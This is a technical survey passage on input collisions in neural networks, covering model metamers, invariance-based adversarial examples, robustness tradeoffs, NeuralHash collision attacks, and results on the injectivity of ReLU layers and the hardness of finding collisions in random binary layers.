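In practice, gradient descent makes $D_k$ small but not exactly zero, so the collisions it finds are approximate. Whether $D_k$ is small enough depends on how far apart the activations of ordinary images are. If two unrelated photographs typically have $D_k = 0.3$, a search that stops at 0.2 has found a pair only slightly closer than unrelated photographs.

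The starting input affects where the search ends. For a single linear layer, with half the squared distance between activations as the loss, the gradient is $W^\top W(x'-x)$, which is a combination of the rows of $W$. Kernel vectors are perpendicular to every row, so descent never changes the part of the starting input that lies in the kernel. For the earlier matrix with rows $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and the target $(1,2,0)$, a search from $(0,0,0)$ ends at $(0,1,1)$, and one from $(3,3,0)$ ends at $(2,3,-1)$. Both endpoints collide with the target. Deep networks, though nonlinear, show a similar tendency. Searches that start from noise often end in something like noise, and searches that start from a photograph can end in an image that still looks like that photograph.

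The choice of layer affects how many inputs match the target. Collisions carry over to later layers, so the set of matching inputs can grow with depth but can't shrink. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that the early layers of convolutional networks are largely invertible. An input that matches the target at those layers will therefore usually look like the target too.

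### Giving one photograph the activations of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a photograph and allowed only tiny changes to it. Given a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$, they solved

$$\min_I \; \|A^{(k)}_\theta(I) - A^{(k)}_\theta(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\delta$ of its value in the source, where $\delta$ is usually 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the new image still looks like the source to people. If the search succeeds, the new image and the guide look nothing alike but form an approximate input collision.

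Most of the experiments used layer FC7 of Caffenet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. FC7 has 4,096 units and comes just before the logits. For 100 random pairs of source and guide images, Caffenet never classified the new image as the source's class and classified it as the guide's class in 95% of cases, although the search did not use class labels. Other networks classified the new image as the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

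The table gives the distance between the new image and the guide as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide, averaged over pairs.

| Layer | Weights | $\delta=5$ | $\delta=10$ | $\delta=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (186,624 activations) | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (4,096 activations) | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
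| FC7 | random, as before training | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the match is close by the standards of natural images. In 71% of cases, the new image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. With $\delta = 10$, the search at the second convolutional layer covers only about a third of the distance to the guide, so the result hardly counts as a collision.

A change of 10 brightness levels can have such a large effect because it builds up over the layers. Sabour and colleagues found that, of the units active for the source or the new image, 78% were active for both at the first convolutional layer, 60% at the third, 33% at the fifth and 12% at FC7. Linearity alone doesn't explain these images, although a common explanation of adversarial examples is that networks are too close to linear, so many small pixel changes add up. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its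 linear approximation around the source and repeated the search, the search got no closer than about 80% of the original distance.

Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be an important cause, because random networks give similar results. The table supports this for orthonormal weights. But with Caffenet's ordinary random initial weights, the remaining distance at $\delta = 10$ is twice as large, so the kind of weights also matters, at least when the changes must be small.

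On handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, the search sometimes worked only when the bound was so loose that traces of the guide became visible. The images are also specific to the network they were made for. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

### Exactly the same logits

Each of these images is an ordinary adversarial example relative to its source. It is also adversarial relative to its guide, because it has almost the same activations but shows something else. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls an input an *invariance-based adversarial example* if the network gives it the same activations, logits or class as a reference input but people would label the two differently.

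To get exact collisions without a search, they built a network that is invertible up to its last step. It turns an image of $d$ numbers into $d$ outputs, and running it backwards recovers the image. The first $C$ outputs, $z_s$, are the logits for the $C$ classes. The classifier doesn't use the remaining $d - C$ outputs, $z_n$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, more than 99% of the outputs are unused.

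They then took the logits of one image and the unused outputs $\tilde z_n$ of another, and ran the network $F$ backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The result had exactly the logits of the first image, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like the second. An input could therefore look like nearly any picture and have any vector of logits. The network was about as accurate as VGG-19 and ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues also ran a gradient search on a standard ResNet-152 and found images that looked like one image but had approximately the logits of another.

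Jacobsen and colleagues showed the problem on a synthetic task where the correct labels don't depend on human judgement. The inputs were points in 100 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, and the network had to tell which sphere each point was on. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. The network had evidently learned some rule other than distance from the centre, and this rule happened to work on the test points.

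### What a classifier has to discard

One could object that these collisions are unsurprising, because a classifier has to discard information. A classifier whose output changed with every shift in lighting or pose would be less accurate.

Jacobsen and colleagues accept that a classifier should discard changes that leave the correct label the same. Their complaint is that networks also discard changes that people would use to tell the classes apart. They trace this to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Write $I(y;x)$ for the mutual information between the label $y$ and the image $x$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In an invertible network this information splits into two parts:

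$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases $I(y;z_s)$, the information the logits contain about the label. If a few features are enough to predict the label on the training data, the loss doesn't require the logits to represent the others. For example, if all boats in the training set are on blue water, a network can recognise them by the water and leave information about the hull in $z_n$.

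As a remedy, they propose training a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and training the network to make this classifier fail. They prove that if $z_n$ contains no information about the label, the logits contain all of it, even for manipulated images. But the proof assumes that the manipulation does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label than it was on the training data, and an attacker's manipulation may violate this assumption.

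*Neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, seems to strengthen the objection. When training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the last-layer activations of all training images with the same label converge towards a single point. Ordinary photographs would then nearly collide without anyone searching for them, and the activations would seem to retain only the label.

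*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested whether activations retain any information beyond the training label. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, had the same label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The variation within each merged class shrank towards zero relative to the variation between classes, as neural collapse predicts. But the activations in each merged class still formed two clusters, one for each original class, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues recovered the clusters without using the original labels, trained a linear classifier on them, and reached over 93% accuracy on the ten original classes of the test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

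Activations that are very close together compared with the distance between classes can still carry information that the training labels never contained, and a new classifier can use it.

This result concerns real photographs, so it doesn't contradict the findings on manipulated images. A network can distinguish real photographs from each other and still give one of them the same activations as a constructed image that shows something else. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would not reveal this, because the set contains no constructed images.

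### Testing the matches on people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran experiments with people to test whether networks discard information that people use. They took the word "metamer" from research on perception, where it means a pair of physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. For example, lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, and according to *MAME* (2025), this is how researchers discovered that people do not sense wavelength directly. A *model metamer* is an input whose activations in a network nearly match those of a natural image or sound.

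Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. For each photograph and layer, they started from noise and minimised $D_k$ over 24,000 steps. ReLU made this harder because its derivative is zero when a unit's pre-activation is negative, so the gradient doesn't show how to activate that unit. They replaced this zero derivative with 1 at the layer they wanted to match. They kept a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same category as the photograph and, by three different measures, their activations matched better than those of random pairs of training images.

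Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6% correct. Feather and colleagues tested only whether people could still name the object in a metamer, however different it looked from the photograph. They used this test because a classifier must discard some information, and training a network only to recognise categories doesn't require it to preserve anything else.

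For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers less often as layer depth increased, and did little better than chance at the last layers. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words, where participants chose from 793 words.

Metamers remained mostly unrecognisable for networks trained without labels, on larger datasets, or on images that encourage them to use shape instead of texture. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training, helped more. It made metamers more recognisable for every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. They also altered AlexNet to filter out fine detail before reducing the resolution, which helped a lot at intermediate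 layers but little at the last ones. No change made late-layer metamers as recognisable as natural images.

The data don't support the simple explanation that adversarial training helps because it makes a network robust. Across all vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. In a larger set of adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

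The images may also look like noise because the search started from noise. Feather and colleagues added a term that rewards smooth images and found that people recognised the results more often, though still less often than the metamers of an adversarially trained network. Poor matches were not the cause, because the correlation between the two sets of activations was usually close to 1, and its small variations did not predict whether people recognised the image. Gradient descent doesn't sample evenly from all inputs that match a target, so the experiment can't measure what share of them people would recognise.

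Showing the metamers to other networks provides the best reply to the objection. If a network discarded only information irrelevant to its task, its metamers would keep the relevant information, and other networks trained on the same task should classify them correctly. But other networks mostly misclassified late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all layers and networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network discards is specific to that network.

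People might have such peculiarities too, different for each person. Nobody can search for a person's metamers in the same way, because that requires access to the activations. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture reduced the peculiarities of networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. That is a fair point about networks, but it doesn't show how many peculiarities people have.

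If metamers are unrecognisable because of peculiarities of single networks, an input that matches a target's activations in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a search that runs for 40,000 steps and switches to the next network every ten. Late-layer metamers from a single VGG-19 or a single vision transformer were still unrecognisable, but the object was visible in images made with four convolutional networks together. About 25 other networks assigned, on average, 42% of the late-layer images to the expected class, compared with less than 20% in most of the earlier experiments.

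Combining networks worked less well for transformers. A set of four standard transformers failed to produce recognisable images. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only with networks, relying on the earlier finding that people and networks recognise the same metamers. That finding may not hold for natural-looking images that networks misclassify.

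*MAME* extends the method by using feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs instead of images or sounds.

### When robustness hides a real change

Adversarial training brought the metamers closer to what people recognise. But Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that it can also make a network miss changes that people notice. The reason lies in how developers define a small change. They usually choose a norm and a bound $\varepsilon$, and train the network to give the same class to every input within that distance. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that would lead people to give $x$ a different label:

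$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{people give } x + \Delta \text{ a different label}\}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, training forces the network to keep the old label for an image that people now read differently. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the network may still fail on larger changes that don't affect the label. No single bound fits every change, because shifting a digit slightly changes many pixels by a large amount without affecting its identity, whereas in one example changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always ranks images of the same class as closer is as hard as solving the classification task.

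As an extreme example of how the problem produces collisions, suppose a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. On purely black-and-white digits, the network is then perfectly robust to changes of less than 0.5 per pixel, because rounding removes them. If someone adds a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that turns the digit into another one, people can see the stroke, but rounding removes it too, so the two images have the same activations from the first step on.

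Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to MNIST digits that would alter the label. An automated method compared each digit with shifted and rotated digits of other classes, and one author also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

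The table shows how often three networks agreed with the new label on images that people now put in a different class. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed for robustness, and the adversarially trained network used a bound of 0.3.

| Change to the digit | Undefended network | Binary-ABS | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, any amount | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
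| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The robust networks did worse in every row. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that networks trained for this kind of robustness are more vulnerable than undefended ones. The undefended network was not reliable either. The figures for the 0.3 bound are based on few images, because only 21 of 100 automated attempts at that bound clearly changed the label people gave the image.

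The problem also affects networks with a mathematical guarantee. One network is proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but its definition of a correct answer is the original label, even when people no longer read the changed image that way.

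MNIST is so uniform that ordinary test accuracy doesn't suffer. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in this dataset, and a network can rely on it because small changes hardly affect it. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

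These examples need to share only a predicted class, not activations, so they don't contradict the metamer experiments. Tramèr and colleagues point out that *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite effect in robust networks, where it is hard to find two inputs with nearly the same logits that people label differently. Adversarial training can therefore make deep collisions between unlike images harder to find, while also making the predicted class less responsive to small changes that matter.

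### Perceptual hashing

Collisions have practical consequences in systems that compare images by a network's output. A perceptual hash turns an image into a short string of bits. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it should give the same string for a resized or slightly edited copy, so that a service can recognise images already on its list. Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to compute a 96-bit hash, was designed to detect known images of child sexual abuse.

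Exact collisions are much easier to find for such a hash because its last step records only whether each real number computed by the network is above or below a threshold. To produce an identical hash, a search only has to bring each number to the same side of its threshold as the target's. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020) showed that an attacker who knows the hash function can produce exact collisions between nearly any two images with tiny changes to one of them. This worked for hashes with and without neural networks. Targeting values other than the final hash also produced collisions that carried over to other hash sizes and network architectures, so an attacker may not need to know every detail of the system.

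An attacker could have full access to the NeuralHash model, because someone had extracted and published its weights. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek and colleagues (2021) forced collisions for about 90% of the images they tried. Most of the altered images had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. The researchers warn that someone could use such images to attack the service provider or to incriminate political opponents.

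NeuralHash collisions also occur naturally. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) cites two searches from 2021 that found them among unaltered public images. If unrelated images had independent, random 96-bit hashes, the probability of finding a matching pair among a million images would be only about $6 \times 10^{-18}$, so NeuralHash outputs are far from random. Thresholds also remove the geometric reason to expect natural collisions to be rare. The images that share a hash can fill a region of the input space, and two photographs can easily fall into the same region.

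Struppek and colleagues also found that shifting, rotating, flipping or cropping an image, or changing its brightness or contrast, can change its NeuralHash and help it escape detection. The hash thus gives some different images the same string and some altered copies of one image different strings, so making it more or less sensitive would not solve the problem.

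## When collisions cannot exist and when they are hard to find

Every network discussed so far has collisions, exact or approximate, and someone who knows the weights can usually find them. A network could avoid this by being injective, so that no two inputs collide, or by having collisions that nobody can find in a reasonable time, as people believe of cryptographic hash functions. Most results on both cases are about single layers.

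### How wide an injective ReLU layer must be

A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs, $m$ units and no biases maps $x$ to $\max(Wx, 0)$. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) prove that this layer is injective exactly when, for every input $x$, the rows $w_i$ of $W$ with $w_i \cdot x \ge 0$ span the input space $\mathbb{R}^n$.

To prove one direction, suppose these rows fail to span the space for some $x$. Then some nonzero vector $v$ is perpendicular to all of them. As with the polytopes described earlier, a small enough step $tv$ changes no activation, so $x$ and $x + tv$ collide. Conversely, suppose $x$ and $y$ collide, and take any unit whose pre-activation is zero or more at their midpoint. Its pre-activations at $x$ and $y$ are either both positive, and therefore equal, or both at most zero. In the second case both must be zero, because their average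 is at least zero. So $x - y$ is perpendicular to the rows of all such units, and those rows don't span the space.

This condition requires an injective layer to have width $m \ge 2n$. At any $x$ where no pre-activation is zero, the active rows must span $n$ dimensions, so there are at least $n$ of them. The remaining rows are active at $-x$, and there must be at least $n$ of those too. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, an injective first layer needs at least 1,568 units.

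With exactly $2n$ units, the only design that works takes $n$ linearly independent rows and adds, for each, a second row pointing in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, for example, the rows can be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The outputs are $\max(x_1,0)$, $\max(x_2,0)$, $\max(-x_1,0)$ and $\max(-x_2,0)$, and subtracting the third from the first recovers $x_1$.

Four units in another arrangement can fail to prevent collisions. The matrix with rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ has a kernel that contains only zero, and no nonzero input turns all four units off. But when both coordinates of the input are negative, only the last row is active, and one row can't span a plane. The inputs $(-1,-3)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give $(0,0,0,4)$.

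A layer with biases is injective if deleting the units with negative biases and setting the other biases to zero leaves an injective layer. A lemma in the preprint by Puthawala and colleagues also states the converse, which is false. Shifting $x_1$ by one in the good example gives the outputs $\max(x_1 - 1, 0)$, $\max(1 - x_1, 0)$, $\max(x_2,0)$ and $\max(-x_2,0)$. This layer is still injective, but deleting the unit with bias $-1$ leaves three units, which are too few for injectivity. The minimum of $2n$ units holds with biases as well, because far from the origin the biases no longer affect which units are active.

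Independent Gaussian weights need more width. Puthawala and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 if $m \le 3.3n$ and to 1 if $m \ge 10.5n$. An earlier result needed only $2.1n$ units, but it was about inverting the layer around one given point. A given input activates about half the rows, so with $2.1n$ units it activates about $1.05n$, which is usually enough for that input. Injectivity requires enough active rows in all of the exponentially many regions, and some of those regions have fewer than $n$.

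An injective layer can still have approximate collisions. For a layer that meets the condition, Puthawala and colleagues show that

$$\|\max(Wx,0) - \max(Wy,0)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2m}}\,\|x-y\|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the active rows of any region stretch a vector. If $\sigma$ is tiny, the bound allows two distant inputs to have nearly the same activations. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them by zero, has the same weakness. It adds no exact collisions to those of $W$, but with a slope near zero it may barely separate some inputs.

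A chain of injective layers is injective. If each layer had to double the width, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024, but this isn't necessary, because a later layer only has to separate the vectors that earlier layers can produce. For instance, ReLU is not injective on all vectors, but it is injective on the outputs of an earlier ReLU, because they are already zero or positive and it leaves them unchanged. Puthawala and colleagues use random projections to show that doubling the dimension once, from the network's input to its output, can be enough.

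### Deciding whether a layer is injective

One way to test the condition is to list all the regions and check whether the active rows span the space in each. But the number of regions can grow exponentially, and Puthawala and colleagues left open whether a faster method exists. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete. This means that every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case a region whose active rows don't span the space. It also means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield one for every other problem with quickly checkable "no" answers. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no algorithm can decide the question for every layer in polynomial time.

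The proof turns a graph problem into a layer. The graph is a set of points joined by arrows, and each point $i$ has a height $x_i$. The last point's height is fixed at 0, and the other heights are the layer's inputs. For each arrow from point $i$ to point $j$, the layer has a unit that computes $\max(x_j - x_i, 0)$, which is the height difference if the arrow leads uphill and 0 otherwise. If the uphill arrows connect every point to the fixed one, the outputs determine all the heights. If they leave out some group of points, raising the whole group slightly changes no output, which gives a collision.

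Arrows that lead downhill can't form a cycle. The layer therefore has a collision exactly when deleting some cycle-free set of arrows splits the graph in two. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. Each row of the layer's weight matrix has at most two nonzero entries, so deciding whether a layer has a collision can be hard even when the layer is very sparse.

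They also show that no algorithm runs in time subexponential in $m + n$ unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This widely used assumption is that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Checking all $2^m$ patterns of active and inactive units is therefore close to the best possible in terms of $m$.

Layers with few inputs are easier to check. For a layer with $n$ inputs, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a bad region by deciding, one unit at a time, which units are active there. Helly's theorem, a result from geometry, limits the choice to $n+1$ candidates at each level of the search. Each level adds a linearly independent row, so there are at most $n$ levels. The running time is therefore about $(n+1)^n$ times a polynomial in the input size. For three inputs, the factor $(n+1)^n$ is only 64, however many units the layer has. For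 784 inputs it is about $10^{2270}$, far more than the number of activation patterns of 1,568 units.

This hardness result is worst-case. It rules out a method that is fast on every weight matrix, but leaves open how hard typical or trained matrices are. Many matrices are easy. For example, a layer with fewer than $2n$ units always has collisions that are easy to find. For a random $x$, either $x$ or $-x$ has fewer than $n$ active rows, and a small step perpendicular to those rows gives a colliding input. Cryptography needs collisions to be hard to find for randomly drawn matrices. If they were hard to find only for a few contrived matrices, a random draw would almost certainly give an easy one.

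### Binary inputs and random weights

Benedetti and colleagues look for layers whose collisions are hard to find on average. Their layer computes $f(x) = \varphi(Ax)$, where $x$ consists of $n$ numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The entries of $A$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, so each of the $m$ pre-activations has variance 1. The activation function $\varphi$ turns each pre-activation into $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker knows $A$ but can't choose it. The ratio $\alpha = m/n$ is called the density, and collisions must exist when it is below 1. Studying one layer is enough because later layers preserve any collision.

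With probability one, no two distinct binary inputs have the same pre-activations, because their difference has entries $-2$, $0$ or $2$ and the kernel of the Gaussian matrix $A$ contains no nonzero vector of that form. If the inputs could be any real numbers, adding a nonzero kernel vector to an input would give a collision. Binary inputs collide only because $\varphi$ keeps a single bit of each pre-activation, and the difficulty of finding these collisions depends on which bit it keeps.

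The simplest choice, $\varphi(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)$, is vulnerable to a second-preimage attack. The attacker picks a random $x$, computes $y = \mathrm{sign}(Ax)$, and gives only $A$ and $y$ to a solver that looks for an input with output $y$. Physicists call this task the teacher-student problem, and approximate message passing solves it well in practice. The solver gives one answer for each of at most $2^m$ outputs, so it can return at most $2^m$ of the $2^n$ possible inputs. The probability that it returns $x$ itself is therefore at most $2^{m-n}$, which is at most one half when $m < n$. Benedetti and colleagues put the limit of the attack at density 1.1. They call the result heuristic because nobody has proved that message passing works throughout this range.

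### Pushing every unit into the flat region

A second attack works on any activation function that is constant from some threshold $\kappa$ upwards. The attacker only needs to find two inputs for which every pre-activation exceeds $\kappa$, because both then have the same output.

Benedetti and colleagues do this with an online algorithm, which reads the matrix one column at a time and must fix each input bit before it sees the next column. After some columns, let $s_i$ be the sum that unit $i$ has accumulated so far, suitably rescaled. The algorithm keeps track of

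$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\lambda s_i}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{2/\pi},$$

which is large if any unit lags far behind. Choosing $+1$ for the next bit adds the new column to the sums, and choosing $-1$ subtracts it. The algorithm takes the sign that helps the lagging units most, and on average this reduces $\Phi$ by a factor of $1 - c/m$, for some positive constant $c$. After a number of columns proportional to $m$, only a small share of the units is still too low. A final phase then concentrates on the lowest units and repeatedly halves the group it attends to.

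To get two inputs instead of one, the algorithm gives them opposite bits in a first block of columns. After that, it gives both inputs the same bits, so they differ only in that block. For each unit, the algorithm tracks the lower of the two sums, and once this exceeds the threshold, both do.

The attack has a natural limit. Each weight has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a sign that must suit $m$ units at once helps any single unit by only about $0.8/\sqrt{m}$ of that size. Over $n$ columns the gains add up to roughly

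$$n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{0.8}{\sqrt m} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

The theorem by Benedetti and colleagues therefore requires $\kappa$ to be below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. It also requires a low density and allows the two inputs to differ in only a small fraction of their bits.

In simulations with $n = 420$, the algorithm almost always succeeded when $\kappa\sqrt{\alpha}$ was small and almost never did when it was large. With $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\kappa = 0.03$, it kept working as $n$ grew to 2,600, but with $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\kappa = 0.09$, its success rate quickly fell towards zero. Benedetti and colleagues read this as evidence that the product $\kappa\sqrt{\alpha}$ controls success. The product can't be the only factor, because the theorem requires a low density even at $\kappa = 0$, where the product is always zero.

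### The overlap gap property

To block this attack, an activation function should keep switching between $+1$ and $-1$ over the whole range that the attacker can reach. Benedetti and colleagues give each unit $i$ its own random thresholds $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{iK}$ between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ and define

$$\varphi_i(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{sign}(z - t_{ij}),$$

so that the output flips each time $z$ passes a threshold. The thresholds are public and stay the same for every input.

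Their argument that collisions are now hard to find relies on the *overlap gap property*. The overlap of two strings of $+1$s and $-1$s is their inner product divided by their length. It is 1 for identical strings and 0 for strings that agree in half the places. A problem has an overlap gap if any two of its solutions are either close together or far apart. For example, every pair of solutions might have an overlap either above 0.9 or below 0.6.

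Such a gap makes stable algorithms fail, where stable means that a small change in the problem changes the answer only slightly. Suppose we replace the entries of $A$ a few at a time until the matrix is completely new. A stable algorithm's answer changes in small steps from a solution for the old matrix to an unrelated solution for the new one, so its overlap with the first answer must at some point lie between 0.6 and 0.9. If the gap also holds between solutions for different matrices along the way, the algorithm must fail on at least one of them.

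For collisions, a "solution" is a pair of inputs $(x, y)$, and the overlap between two collisions is the average of the overlap between their first inputs and the overlap between their second inputs. Benedetti and colleagues use a version of the property that forbids any $r$ collisions from having all their pairwise overlaps in a certain window. The forbidden distances can be small. If the two inputs in each collision differ in at least 5% of their bits, the definition allows a window from about 0.967 to 0.98, where two collisions differ in 1% to 1.7% of their bits.

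The proof bounds the expected number of groups of $r$ suitable input pairs in which every pair collides. With enough thresholds, two well-separated inputs agree on any one output with probability about $1/2$, so all $r$ pairs agree on it with probability about $2^{-r}$, and on all $m$ outputs with probability about $2^{-r\alpha n}$. There are at most $2^{2n}$ choices for the first pair and relatively few for each further pair, which must be close to the first. Once $r$ is somewhat larger than $2/\alpha$, the expected number of colliding groups is far below one, so there are almost certainly none.

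To turn the gap into a lower bound, Benedetti and colleagues imagine running an online algorithm on $r$ matrices that share their first $t$ columns and are independent afterwards. The algorithm sets the first $t$ bits using only the shared columns, so these bits are the same in every run. Randomly flipping the signs of later columns, and undoing the flips in the answers, makes the remaining bits agree about half the time. The overlap between runs is then close to $t/n$, and $t$ can be chosen to put it inside the forbidden window. If the algorithm finds a collision in one matrix with probability $p$, it finds one in all $r$ with probability at least $p^r$. Success on all $r$ matrices would almost always produce a forbidden group, so $p$ must be exponentially small.

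The resulting theorem covers every density between 0 and 1. For suitable constants $\delta$ and $C$ that depend on $\alpha$, if $K$ is odd, $\kappa^2 \ge C/\alpha$ and $K \ge C\kappa/\sqrt{\delta}$, then every online algorithm has probability at most $2^{-\Omega(\alpha n)}$ of finding two colliding inputs whose overlap is between $-(1-\delta)$ and $1-\delta$.

The restriction to online algorithms is the most serious. A real attacker has the whole matrix from the start and can revise any bit. Message passing, which breaks the sign activation, is not an online algorithm. Benedetti and colleagues say that they prove nothing against message-passing, spectral, algebraic, lattice-based or quantum methods.

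The theorem also covers only *extensive* collisions, where the two inputs differ in a constant fraction of their bits. A collision between inputs that differ in only ten bits would be just as useful to an attacker. An error-correcting code in front of the layer can exclude such pairs, since it turns any two different messages into strings that differ in many places. But the code also makes the messages longer, so the combined function still compresses only if the density is below the code's rate (message length divided by encoded length).

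The proof requires $K$ to be odd because it raises both sides of an inequality to the power $K$. That step can fail for even $K$ when one side is negative, and Benedetti and colleagues don't treat that case. The number of thresholds may also have to be very large. One sufficient condition contains the factor $2^r r^3$, and at density 0.5 the count requires $r$ to be at least 5, so this factor is at least 4,000.

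Benedetti and colleagues conjecture that the hardness extends to all polynomial-time algorithms, so that for any fixed $K$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$, extensive collisions are hard to find above some density less than 1. As worded, the conjecture includes $K = 1$ with a tiny $\kappa$, where the activation is almost the plain sign function, for which message passing can find collisions. The conjecture probably needs to require a minimum number of thresholds.

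### The symmetric binary perceptron

The *symmetric binary perceptron*, $\varphi(z) = \mathrm{sign}(\kappa - |z|)$, lies between the easy and the apparently hard activations. It outputs $+1$ if the pre-activation is within $\kappa$ of zero. For small $\kappa$ and low density, the online algorithm finds a collision by pushing every pre-activation past $\kappa$. For very large $\kappa$, nearly every output is $+1$, so collisions are trivial. In between, for example at $\kappa \approx 0.675$ and $\alpha \approx 0.9$, neither a successful attack nor a hardness proof is known. At this $\kappa$, a Gaussian pre-activation is equally likely to give $+1$ or $-1$.

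Two related results suggest that collisions are hard to find, but neither proves it. Gamarnik and colleagues found an overlap gap in the second-preimage version of the problem, but only for very small $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, and an attacker who may choose both inputs has an easier task. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that finding an input with a prescribed output is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard, but their proof requires far more inputs than outputs and doesn't apply when $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$.

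### The same mathematics with weights and inputs exchanged

The group's earlier preprint, *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, September 2025), uses "collision" in a different sense. Its abstract defines a collision as two sets of weights that assign the same labels to all the data. This is not an input collision as defined here, because our definition holds the weights fixed.

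Both papers nevertheless use the same formula, $f_A(x) = \varphi(Ax)$. In the preprint, each row of $A$ is a data point and $x$ contains the binary weights of a single unit, which labels all the points. In the later paper, each row of $A$ contains the weights of one unit and $x$ is the input. A matrix with two rows and three columns can represent two data points labeled by one unit with three weights, or two units that receive the same three inputs. Any theorem about pairs $x \neq x'$ with $\varphi(Ax) = \varphi(Ax')$ holds under both readings. Weights and inputs can be swapped this way only when there is one layer, because a deeper network does not treat them symmetrically.

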